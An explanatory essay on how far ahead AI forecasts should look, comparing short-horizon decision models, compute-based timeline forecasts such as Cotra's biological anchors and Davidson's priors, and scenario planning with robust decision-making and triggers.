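The best policy is a weighted average of the existing *X* and the expected best choices for the present and all future periods. The weights shrink steadily with distance into the future. If *α* = 3, which Millner and Heyen consider fairly large, and the decision-maker values each period's costs at 95% of the previous period's, each period counts about 55% as much as the one before it. Expected conditions ten periods ahead therefore count only about 0.2% as much as present ones.

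Long-range forecasts can still look valuable in this model if the calculation leaves out the later forecasts that the decision-maker would receive anyway. When Millner and Heyen considered each forecast horizon separately in this way, a little extra accuracy about the distant future was often worth the most, because the distant future is the most uncertain and early warnings reduce the cost of adjustment.

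Millner and Heyen gave a hypothetical decision-maker a fixed budget of accuracy to divide among forecasts at different distances. The best division put most of the budget on forecasts one to four periods ahead. Very little went to forecasts more than ten periods ahead, even when adjustment was very expensive. An accurate short forecast helps with current decisions and corrects the errors of older long-range forecasts as the date approaches.

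A period in the model is the time between forecast updates, which might be a day for weather or three months for inflation. Ten periods could therefore be ten days or ten years. The result supports short horizons in general, but it cannot show that AI forecasters should limit their forecasts to two years or five years.

### When a short forecast comes too late

Suppose an agency will need either 100 or 300 inspectors in year ten, and a forecast made in year nine will show which. If hiring takes a year, the agency can wait for that forecast and then hire the right number. An earlier forecast would help only by making the hiring less rushed.

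If training takes eight years, the agency must decide in year two how many people to train, seven years before the forecast arrives. Suppose each missing inspector costs three units and each unneeded one costs one. Training 100 people has an expected cost of 300 units, from a 50% chance of being 200 inspectors short. Training 300 has an expected cost of 100 units, from a 50% chance of having 200 too many. The agency should therefore train 300. A perfect forecast in year two would save it 100 units on average, but the forecast in year nine comes too late to affect how many people it trains.

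Millner and Heyen's result does not cover the second case, because changes in their model take effect immediately. They accept that decisions with a fixed delay between action and outcome need forecasts that cover at least the length of the delay. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (American Economic Association, 2021) gives the example of farmers, who choose their crops at the start of the season and cannot switch if the weather is bad a few months later.

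The model also leaves out catastrophes. How bad a choice is depends only on how far it is from the best one, so choosing too little is as bad as choosing too much by the same amount. Millner and Heyen acknowledge that if some states of the world matter more than others, information about those states will be worth more.

They also assume that the decision-maker cannot influence the conditions being forecast. They consider this reasonable for a town adapting to climate change, but not for the whole world deciding how much to cut emissions. In AI, the model suits a school deciding how to respond to new chatbots better than a government whose laws could change which systems companies build.

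### Distant dangers and present harms

The best-known complaint about attention to distant AI comes from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng compared work on preventing AI from turning evil with work on overpopulation on Mars. He said Mars might become overcrowded and polluted hundreds of years after people colonise it, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Ng was more worried that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labourers. A year later, according to Fortune (2016), he said he did not object to committees studying killer robots but did not want to be on one.

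Ng's comparison depends partly on a very long-range forecast that evil AI is perhaps hundreds or thousands of years away. Someone who expects human-level AI in the 2030s could accept his reasoning and still want to work on the danger now. Ng's other point, that he did not know how to work on the problem productively, depends less on that forecast.

Other critics object that talk of distant dangers hinders action on present ones. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature*'s editors wrote that people should "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and called for "serious discussion about actual risks" and action to contain them. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes both passages. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy groups in the global North for trying to reduce future suffering "while remaining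 ignorant of actual suffering" in poorer countries. It also reports a warning from Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, including cyber attacks and disinformation.

Distant dangers may be distracting partly because they make better stories. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interviewee from the arts and humanities pointed out that thought experiments about artificial general intelligence are vivid and therefore easy to discuss, but that this does not make the scenarios they describe the greatest risk.

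In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether stories about existential risk from AI make people less worried about its present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants from the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain. The third, in June, had 4,800 from the United States.

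Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started with real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The third experiment included all three ratings.

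The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

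| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
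| Impact if they happened | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only change that passed the usual threshold was an increase in concern. The best evidence of distraction was the 0.42-point fall in May, which narrowly missed the threshold and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants in every group in June also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

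These results count against the claim that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They are weaker evidence about years of news coverage, because each participant read only five headlines. They also cannot show whether concern about existential risk takes money or political attention from other problems. A person can rate two dangers highly, but money that a research funder spends on one is not available for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulation remain an open question.

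To settle that question, critics would need to show that talk of existential risk caused the neglect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one common version of the argument, in which such talk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. It offers a simpler explanation for the investment: ChatGPT attracted money to AI, and the resulting rush made people more worried about existential risk. Even if the talk increased investment, critics would still have to show that the investment distracted from present harms.

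The distraction argument is also a poor guide to how far ahead to forecast. The harms of current AI can last for decades, as Prunkl and Whittlestone noted, and a forecast of extreme danger can cover only the next few years.

### Long lead times and irreversible outcomes

The main objection to forecasting only a few years ahead is that many important decisions, like those about the agency's eight-year training programme, have to be made long before their results are needed, so an accurate forecast made the year before comes too late. A law can take years to draft, pass and put into force. A power plant takes years to build and then runs for decades, so its owners need to estimate demand long after it opens. Safety researchers may have to start well before anyone builds the systems they hope to make safe.

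The objection is stronger when outcomes are irreversible, because revising a plan does not help after a permanent loss. Narayanan and Kapoor concede at the start of their argument against existential risk estimates that by the time there is concrete evidence of such a risk, it may be too late.

Supporters of short horizons can reply that people may need a forecast nobody is able to produce. The agency should train 300 inspectors unless the chance of needing them falls below 25%, the point at which both options have an expected cost of 150 units. A long-range forecast that lowers the chance from 50% to 40% would not change the decision, but a mistaken forecast of 20% would lead the agency to choose the worse option. The agency therefore needs a forecaster with real long-range skill, which nobody can demonstrate according to the feedback argument.

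Even on this reply, the agency still relies on a long-range forecast. Its decision to train 300 people depends on a judgement, made eight years ahead, that the two outcomes are equally likely. Refusing to publish that judgement would only make it harder for others to check.

A more practical reply is to make long-term plans easier to revise. *When Decay Meets Stakes*, a post on the EA Forum, proposes that forecasters make public, scored predictions of near-term developments and link them in a causal chain to the distant outcome. Decision-makers would keep long-term commitments reversible unless they passed these tests. The agency could do something similar by training 300 people and dismissing 200 in year nine if it did not need them. But reversible plans help more when useful evidence arrives early, and dismissing the 200 in year nine would save only an eighth of the cost of training them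 if training costs the same each year.

Short-term forecasts could also provide early warnings. In *Early-warning Forecasting Center* (2022), Linch Zhang proposed an organisation of 50 to 1,000 people that would continually forecast possible crises from about a week to three years ahead. Some teams would review every question every three to twelve months, and others would try to update forecasts within 24 hours of new evidence. If the chance of an extreme pandemic passed a set threshold, the centre would alert people who could respond. Zhang thought even two or three weeks' notice could be very useful in such a crisis.

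Zhang thought the case for AI was less clear, because nobody yet knew which signs to watch for, but hoped that researchers would know much more within ten years. One commenter asked what people could usefully do with the extra time. For AI, that depends on how long each action takes. A few weeks might be enough to delay the release of a dangerous model, but not to train inspectors or complete a research programme. Zhang did not know whether people could forecast important events more than ten years ahead, and recommended working on both short- and long-range forecasting.

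## The case for forecasting decades ahead

Forecasters who look decades ahead argue that some quantities change steadily enough to project over long periods, and that a rough range of dates is often enough to choose between plans. They rarely claim to know the year an invention will arrive. They also think long-range forecasts are unavoidable, because people who plan without making one still act on a guess about the future.

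The price of computing power is the standard example of steady change. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) thought it easier to predict how much computation a given sum will buy in twenty years than which kind of computer will do the work. Buyers want cheap computation and care little how engineers provide it. Brundage cites research in which a simple exponential trend (growth by the same percentage every year) described progress in many other technologies surprisingly well. Sarma and colleagues think that the future of AI can be partly inferred from trends in computing power and from "scaling laws", the regular relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it.

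The agency with the eight-year training programme relied on an unstated forecast of this kind. A government that makes no plans for very capable AI is acting as though such AI is distant or harmless. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", in which people notice that a forecast of dramatic change might be wrong and conclude that life will carry on as normal. But an unreliable forecast can err in either direction, so the change might come sooner than predicted.

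Whether a formal forecast improves on an unstated one depends on the method behind it.

### Matching the brain's computing power

The oldest forecasts based on computing power give the year when a machine as fast as the human brain should become affordable. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations per second to do the work of the retina. He multiplied this by 10,000 to get ten trillion for the whole brain, and expected human-level AI by about 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

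Around the same time, the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second for each connection. The result was 20 million billion calculations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's original figure. Kurzweil expected human-level AI in the late 2020s.

Exponential growth makes this disagreement less serious than it looks. A factor of 2,000 is about eleven doublings, so if the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, an error of that size in the brain's estimated speed shifts the forecast date by about 22 years. That is too much for a plan that depends on the right decade, but acceptable for one that needs only the right century.

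Moravec's first date passed without human-level AI, but a lack of hardware does not seem to be the reason. Muehlhauser reported in 2015 that anyone could already rent computing power equal to a brain's, by Moravec's method, for about $3 an hour. Kurzweil's date has not arrived, and it no longer looks extreme next to Metaculus users' median forecast of 2032 for a "general AI system".

Muehlhauser gave such extrapolations very little weight, partly because estimates of the brain's computation varied widely. The dates AI Impacts had collected ran from about 2019 to 2087. Another reason was that most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the main obstacle. He observed that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for some time, but nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own energy and built a home with others. Forecasters sometimes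 added years for the difficulty of software, but every such adjustment he had seen was a guess.

He was also unimpressed that the extrapolations agreed with expert surveys, because Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates were well known and many of the experts may have been repeating them.

Later experience supports part of the case for hardware. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, notes that researchers proposed many of today's successful methods decades ago, but that they became competitive only once there was enough computing power to run them. But software has mattered almost as much. According to Epoch AI figures that Alexander cites, the computation available for training the leading models has recently grown 3.6-fold a year, while better algorithms have made each unit of it three times as effective each year.

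Moravec also left out training. He estimated the computation needed to run a mind, but modern AI systems must first learn from enormous amounts of data, which takes far more computation than answering a single question afterwards.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's 2022 summary divides her calculation into two parts: how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, and when somebody could pay for it.

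Nobody knew the answer to the first question, so Cotra made six estimates from biology, called "biological anchors", and weighted each by how plausible she found it. The table gives the estimates in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run.

| Anchor | What training must match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
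| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model learning tasks of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized model learning tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized model learning tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
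| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are much too low.

The three neural network anchors have most of the weight. For each of them, Cotra in effect multiplied three numbers:

training computation = operations per second of experience × effective horizon × number of training examples

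A "second of experience" is the time in which a model takes in as much data as a person does in one second. The effective horizon, which is unrelated to a forecast horizon, is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A few words may be enough to judge a change in how a model completes sentences, but judging a change in how it runs a research project could take months. If the horizon is a thousand times longer, training requires a thousand times as much computation. Cotra considered the length of the effective horizon the largest uncertainty in the report.

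Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), explains why the second half of the calculation matters. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy at the time, put the cost of training a model larger than a human brain on the hardest tasks at about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap:

- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.
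- The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen by a factor of a million.
- Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest national economy.

For each year, these trends give the largest training run that anyone could afford. The probability of transformative AI by that year is roughly the share of the weighted estimates within this limit. This probability was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. When she posted the *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

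### Objections to the anchors

The anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, and some look arbitrary. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. Critics could reasonably question whether an average of such guesses is meaningful.

Alexander answers that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. He thinks the most plausible anchor is a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, and he reports that using it alone barely changes the forecast. He admits that this may have been luck.

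The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander's earlier essay on the dispute, covers his objections. One was that people who make such estimates always conclude, as Cotra had, that AI is about thirty years away. Alexander quotes a dialogue Yudkowsky invented, in which a representative of Open Philanthropy protests that the same method would also have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years. Yudkowsky answers that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another estimate that puts AI thirty years away. Later estimates don't fit this pattern well, since Cotra's median was 18 years away by 2022 and a 2025 update of a related model put AGI five years away.

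Yudkowsky also expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander saw no sign of one by early 2026, but thought Yudkowsky had still been right to expect AI before 2050. Alexander reasoned that if existing methods were going to take until 2050, researchers had thirty years to find better ones, and if existing methods were going to take less time, AI would arrive before 2050 anyway.

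### How the forecast moved

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15%, her 2020 figure, to 35%. She put the chance by 2050 at 60%, with a median of about 2040.

Her most important reason was that she had lowered her requirement for what the AI must be able to do. She had previously imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, including scientific research, but by 2022 she thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because making the field ten times faster would turn ten years of remaining work into one. She also thought that shorter training horizons would be enough, and found that she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected, but she ranked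 this lower among her reasons. Much of the ten-year shift therefore came from rethinking the problem rather than from new measurements.

Cotra acknowledged pressures on her judgement in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier work look worse, which gave her a reason to revise her dates slowly. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and people constantly told her that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early. A model with so many adjustable numbers cannot prevent such pressures from affecting a forecast, but other people can see which numbers have changed.

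In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, and this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox replaced its growth assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements and got a median of 2030.

Alexander traces most of the difference to one assumption. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation. But they expected "effective compute" (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

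GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴. Training compute would reach that anchor in about 21 years if it grew 3.6-fold a year, but in only about 11 years if it grew 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later than the 21-year estimate implies, partly because she expected growth to slow after 2025.

The faulty assumption was about how fast algorithms improve. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She expected slower progress towards transformative AI and assumed about 30% a year, but the real figure was around 200%. Later research found that algorithms improve far faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the study had measured an easy one. Cotra had written in the report that she spent less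 time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

Two critics had noticed the weakness before Alexander did. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model's complexity hid its dependence on one or two numbers, such as the algorithm forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for some of the most important growth rates. This made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

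Alexander concludes that the 2050s are no longer plausible by comparing Cotra's forecast with newer ones. Nobody can score the original yet, because transformative AI has not arrived. He also treats it as a forecast of AGI, but Cotra's target was more demanding. In economic terms, it was AI that could raise world growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. Someone could expect AGI by 2030 and still think growth that fast will take much longer.

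Shorter forecasts have recently erred in the same direction. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 how good AI would be at software engineering by the end of the year. Within about two months, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her predictions already seemed much too conservative.

### Bounds instead of dates

Karnofsky's defence of the biological anchors does not depend on the median being right. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. Cotra's model treats computation as the only serious obstacle and assumes that a developer will train one enormous model by brute force. Karnofsky thought AI would almost certainly not develop that way. He expected many narrower systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually become more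 general.

Karnofsky still thought the model could show which forecasts were hard to defend. Cotra projected that by 2060 developers could afford almost the largest training run anyone could imagine needing. They would also have had forty years to solve other problems, such as finding suitable training data. Anyone who gave transformative AI only a 5% chance by then would have to explain what was likely to delay it for so long. The table gives Karnofsky's probabilities and the range outside which he would struggle to understand someone's view.

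| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could understand |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

The reasoning works best as an upper limit on when AI will arrive. Brute force is an expensive way to build AI, so any cleverer method should bring the date forward. Epoch AI's summary calls the result a "soft upper bound". The bound is soft because some abilities may be impossible to train however much is spent, for example if nobody can give a model millions of attempts at running a research project. Yudkowsky denied that the method gave any bound.

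In a review posted under the draft of Cotra's report, an admirer compared its framework to a climate model and argued that everyone should derive their forecasts from some version of it. People who thought data was the real bottleneck, for example, could raise the training requirement and replace the trend in algorithms with one in data collection. Karnofsky rejected the comparison because climate models are meant to include every major influence on temperature, while Cotra's model leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter. In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he called the framework a tool for informing forecasts, not a complete method for producing them.

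Five years later, Karnofsky's lower limit for 2036 has held up better than his upper one. Hardly any of the recent forecasts described earlier suggest a chance below 10%. But he also wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance above 50%, and Metaculus users now expect the first general AI system, an easier target, in 2032. He based both limits on the same growth rates as Cotra's median, so they were vulnerable to the same mistake.

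Whether such bounds are useful depends on the decision. Karnofsky wanted to know how seriously to take the idea that this could be the most important century in history, and every probability in his table is high enough to justify taking it seriously. Cotra likewise doubted that moving her median from 2050 to 2040 made much practical difference. In theory, the earlier date meant that funders should spend more on AI risk, but a shortage of people to find and assess good projects already limited their spending. A government choosing between a five-year and a twenty-year research programme would need a narrower range than Karnofsky or Cotra did.

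### Forecasting from failure alone

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on "semi-informative priors", Davidson forecast AGI using almost none of the dozens of estimates about brains, chips and budgets that biological anchors require. A prior is a probability held before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson's method gives the probability of AGI for a person who knows only how long researchers have been trying to build it and that they have not yet succeeded.

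The method treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster chooses *f*, the chance of success in the first year. Every failure is a sign that the task is hard, so the estimate for the following year falls a little. After *n* failed years, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

1 − (1/*f* + *n* − 1) / (1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1)

The fraction is the chance of failure in all *m* years. The chance of failure is (1/*f* + *n* − 1)/(1/*f* + *n*) in the first of those years, (1/*f* + *n*)/(1/*f* + *n* + 1) in the second, and so on. In their product, each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, leaving only the first numerator and the last denominator.

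Suppose that *f* is 1/300 and that the trials began in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, and 2036 was 16 years away. The chance of no AGI by 2036 is (300 + 64 − 1)/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 363/379, which is about 96%, so the chance of AGI by then is about 4%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of *f*. The second column gives 1/*f* − 1, the number of years of trying that someone in 1956 would have thought necessary for an even chance of success.

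| *f* | Years for an even chance, as seen in 1956 | Chance by 2036, as seen in 2020 | Chance by 2100, as seen in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 20% | 55% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 12% | 41% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 9% | 33% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 4% | 18% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1.5% | 7% |

Past failures lower an optimist's forecast much more than a pessimist's. Raising *f* from 1/100 to 1/2 makes success in the first year fifty times as likely, but it only slightly more than doubles the chance of success by 2036. That chance can't exceed 20% for any value of *f*, because even someone who was almost certain of success in 1956 has to account for 64 failures. It has no similar lower limit, so a tiny *f* still gives a tiny chance.

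The main objection is that *f* has to come from a reference class, a group of past cases that the forecaster considers similar. Forecasters could group AGI with the goals that serious research fields openly pursue, many of which are achieved within a lifetime. They could equally group it with inventions that have transformed the whole economy, which are much rarer. The first class might suggest an *f* of 1/50 and the second 1/1,000 or less, and the formula provides no way to choose between them.

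Supporters can reply that the method at least makes doubters reveal their assumptions. To get a chance below 1% by 2036, a forecaster must choose an *f* below about 1/1,500. That means believing in 1956 that the field would need about 1,500 years to have an even chance of success. The forecaster may have good reasons to believe this, but probably would not have noticed the assumption without doing the calculation.

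Another objection is that years are not equal, since AI research uses far more people and computers now than in 1956. The formula can account for this if each trial is a fixed amount of research effort instead of a year. If the 16 years after 2020 contain as much effort as the previous 64 did, then *m* and *n* are both 64, and with *f* still at 1/300 the chance by 2036 rises from 4% to 15%. The starting date matters less when *f* is this small. If the trials are years and begin in 2012, when the current wave of AI research took off, the chance is 5%.

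The method also leaves out everything researchers have learned from their attempts. Counting the years from 2020 to 2026 as six more failures lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%, even though AI improved enormously in those years and most other forecasts moved to earlier dates. A forecaster who starts from this prior today therefore has to adjust it for that progress.

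## The case for scenarios instead of dated predictions

People who favour scenarios think governments can prepare for advanced AI without agreeing on when it will arrive. They describe several possible futures and look for plans that would work tolerably in most of them. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) concedes that no tool can reliably predict the future of AI, but argues that considering a wider range of futures makes surprises less likely.

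According to the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), scenarios became a formal planning tool in the late 1950s, when researchers at the RAND Corporation described the conditions in which competing weapons and military strategies would have to perform. Few supporters of scenarios want to abandon forecasting. For example, *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an EA Forum post about existential risk, recommends scenarios as a complement to forecasts.

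### Planning without a date

Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a war over Taiwan. Defence planners may disagree about how likely such a war is, but they prepare for it because it is plausible and would have enormous consequences. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts in the same way, to choose which futures to plan for rather than to settle on a year. They would prioritise futures for which preparation is poor and include some in which AGI arrives very soon.

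Scenarios let planners separate the policies that depend on a date from those that do not. Knowing how to test AI systems will help a government whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Other policies depend on timing. Strict safety rules today make most sense if dangerous AI is near, and waiting to see how many jobs disappear makes most sense if change is slow. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to state their assumptions about timing openly and revisit them as evidence arrives.

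The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios for departments to test their policies against. In the mildest, "Slow Burn", AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks and causes less disruption than expected. In "Take-Off", it outperforms experts at almost all of them, and systems that do not act as intended pose severe risks. The office does not say how likely each scenario is. It assumes the British government takes no new action, so departments can add their own policies and see what changes.

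The office developed its method in 2023 for an earlier set of scenarios. It chose five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate, and gave each two extreme outcomes. This produced 32 combinations. The office removed the implausible ones, and experts voted for the five most varied and informative of the remaining 13. The 2026 set has six uncertainties because the office now treats job losses separately from how widely people use AI.

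The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, started with nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 possible combinations of answers. It discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types. For example, it left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers, though it did not think these futures unlikely. The share of scenarios in such a set that end badly therefore doesn't indicate how likely a bad outcome is.

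### Robust decision-making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision-making, a more formal way to choose a policy when nobody can agree on probabilities. Analysts use it to find a strategy that performs well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures.

Analysts first list the available policies and the uncertain conditions that could affect them. They then estimate how each policy would perform in many different futures, often by running a computer model hundreds or thousands of times. Next they look for conditions shared by the futures in which a policy fails. Finally, they revise the policy to remove the weakness or choose another that does tolerably in most futures.

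Suppose, for example, that a government is choosing between three policies on AI safety. It could wait, build a small agency now and expand it if AI advances quickly, or start a full programme at once. The costs in the table are invented, and include both spending and harm from AI.

| Policy | AI progress slows | AI progress continues | AI progress takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 100 |
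| Small agency, ready to expand | 10 | 20 | 45 |
| Full programme now | 50 | 30 | 25 |

Each policy in the table is the cheapest in one of the three futures, so none is cheapest in all of them. Analysts can compare the policies by their regret, which is how much more a policy costs than the cheapest one for the same future. Waiting has a regret of 75 units if progress takes off (100 − 25), and the full programme has a regret of 50 if progress slows. The small agency's regret never exceeds 20. If the government can tolerate a regret of up to 25, the small agency is the only policy that stays within that limit in all three futures.

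People who disagree about the future may still agree on this policy. Someone certain that progress will slow would give up only 10 units by accepting the small agency, and someone certain of a take-off only 20. The European Environment Agency counts this kind of agreement among the main hoped-for benefits of robust strategies.

Probabilities still matter, but rough ones may be enough. Suppose the government rules out the middle future. Waiting then has the lowest expected cost if the chance of a take-off is below about 15%, the full programme if it is above about 67%, and the small agency if it is in between. A forecaster who puts the chance at 30% and another who puts it at 60% would therefore recommend the same policy.

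The choice also depends on which futures the analysts include. Suppose they add one in which AI takes off before the small agency can expand, so that the agency costs 80 units and the full programme still costs 25. The small agency's largest regret rises to 55, and the full programme, with a largest regret of 50, becomes the safer choice. Adding this future changes the recommendation even though nobody has said how likely it is. The analysts need at least a rough idea of its probability to decide whether it belongs in the table.

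Costs can be as controversial as dates. Many people favour early preparation because they think being unprepared for AGI would be far worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues reply that premature regulation also has costs, such as burdens on small companies and lost research, which are easy to overlook because they are spread out and hard to count. Critics who think the full programme would cost 100 units rather than 50 if progress slows could use the same method and reach a different conclusion.

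### Triggers and conditional forecasts

A policy like the small agency works only if somebody notices when to expand it. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which signs would prompt planners to reconsider their assumptions. They suggest watching for AI systems that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and for AI systems that do more than half of AI research.

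Such triggers can work even when a forecast date is wrong. The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate that the length of software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time grew from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A government that decided in March 2024 to review its plans in 2030 would still be waiting. If it had decided to review them once models could do a full day's work, the review would have come due within two years.

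A trigger needs a measurement that people outside AI companies can trust. The companies have the best data on how much of their research AI does, but competition discourages them from sharing it. Sarma and colleagues also warn against "trip wires" that would automatically set off a fixed response. They note that AI has passed professional exams and other tests that once seemed remarkable, but no single result changed policy much. They conclude that a threshold's significance is hard to judge in advance, so crossing it should lead to a review. But the same history suggests that governments might ignore a trigger that commits them only to a review.

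Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to ask more conditional questions. A government that hears an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't learn whether its own actions would change that chance. Forecasters could instead estimate the chance under different policies, for example with and without an international agreement.

The condition can also be a level of capability. A forecaster could ask how many programmers will be out of work two years after AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks, instead of how many will be out of work in 2032. One person may expect that capability in 2028 and another in 2040, but they can still agree about what would follow. A government could prepare its response now and start counting the two years when the capability appears.

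The date when the capability arrives still matters. If it arrived in 2040 rather than 2028, laws would be different, computing would probably be much cheaper, and employers might adopt the capability at a different speed. The forecast also cannot be scored until two years after the capability arrives.

A trigger also has to give enough warning. The agency that needed eight years to train its inspectors would gain little from a sign that appeared two years before it needed them. Sarma and colleagues accept that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, there may be no time to watch for evidence and adjust. They advise governments to base labour policy on observed job losses, but governments would need to set up better unemployment insurance and retraining years before the losses began.

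### Superhuman intelligence and slow institutions

In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that people cannot foresee what will happen after the creation of superhuman intelligence. This casts doubt on any attempt to describe the distant future of AI. Vinge argued that superhuman minds would drive progress and create still greater minds, and that our existing models of the world would stop working. He compared the change to the appearance of human beings among the animals.

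Vinge was nevertheless willing to date the event itself. He expected that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. His argument therefore gives little support to people who prefer scenarios to dates, because it implies that a description of life after superhuman AI is worth even less than a forecast of when it will arrive.

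One reply is that people can predict some results of intelligence even if they cannot predict the steps. A weak chess player cannot foresee a leading program's moves, but can be almost certain that the program will win. Similarly, people might predict that a superhuman AI would achieve its goals, or that it could not break the laws of physics. The comparison is limited because people know that a chess program's goal is to win, but may not know a superhuman AI's goals. Vinge's argument also does not rule out scenarios about the years before such AI exists, when people would have to carry out most of their plans.

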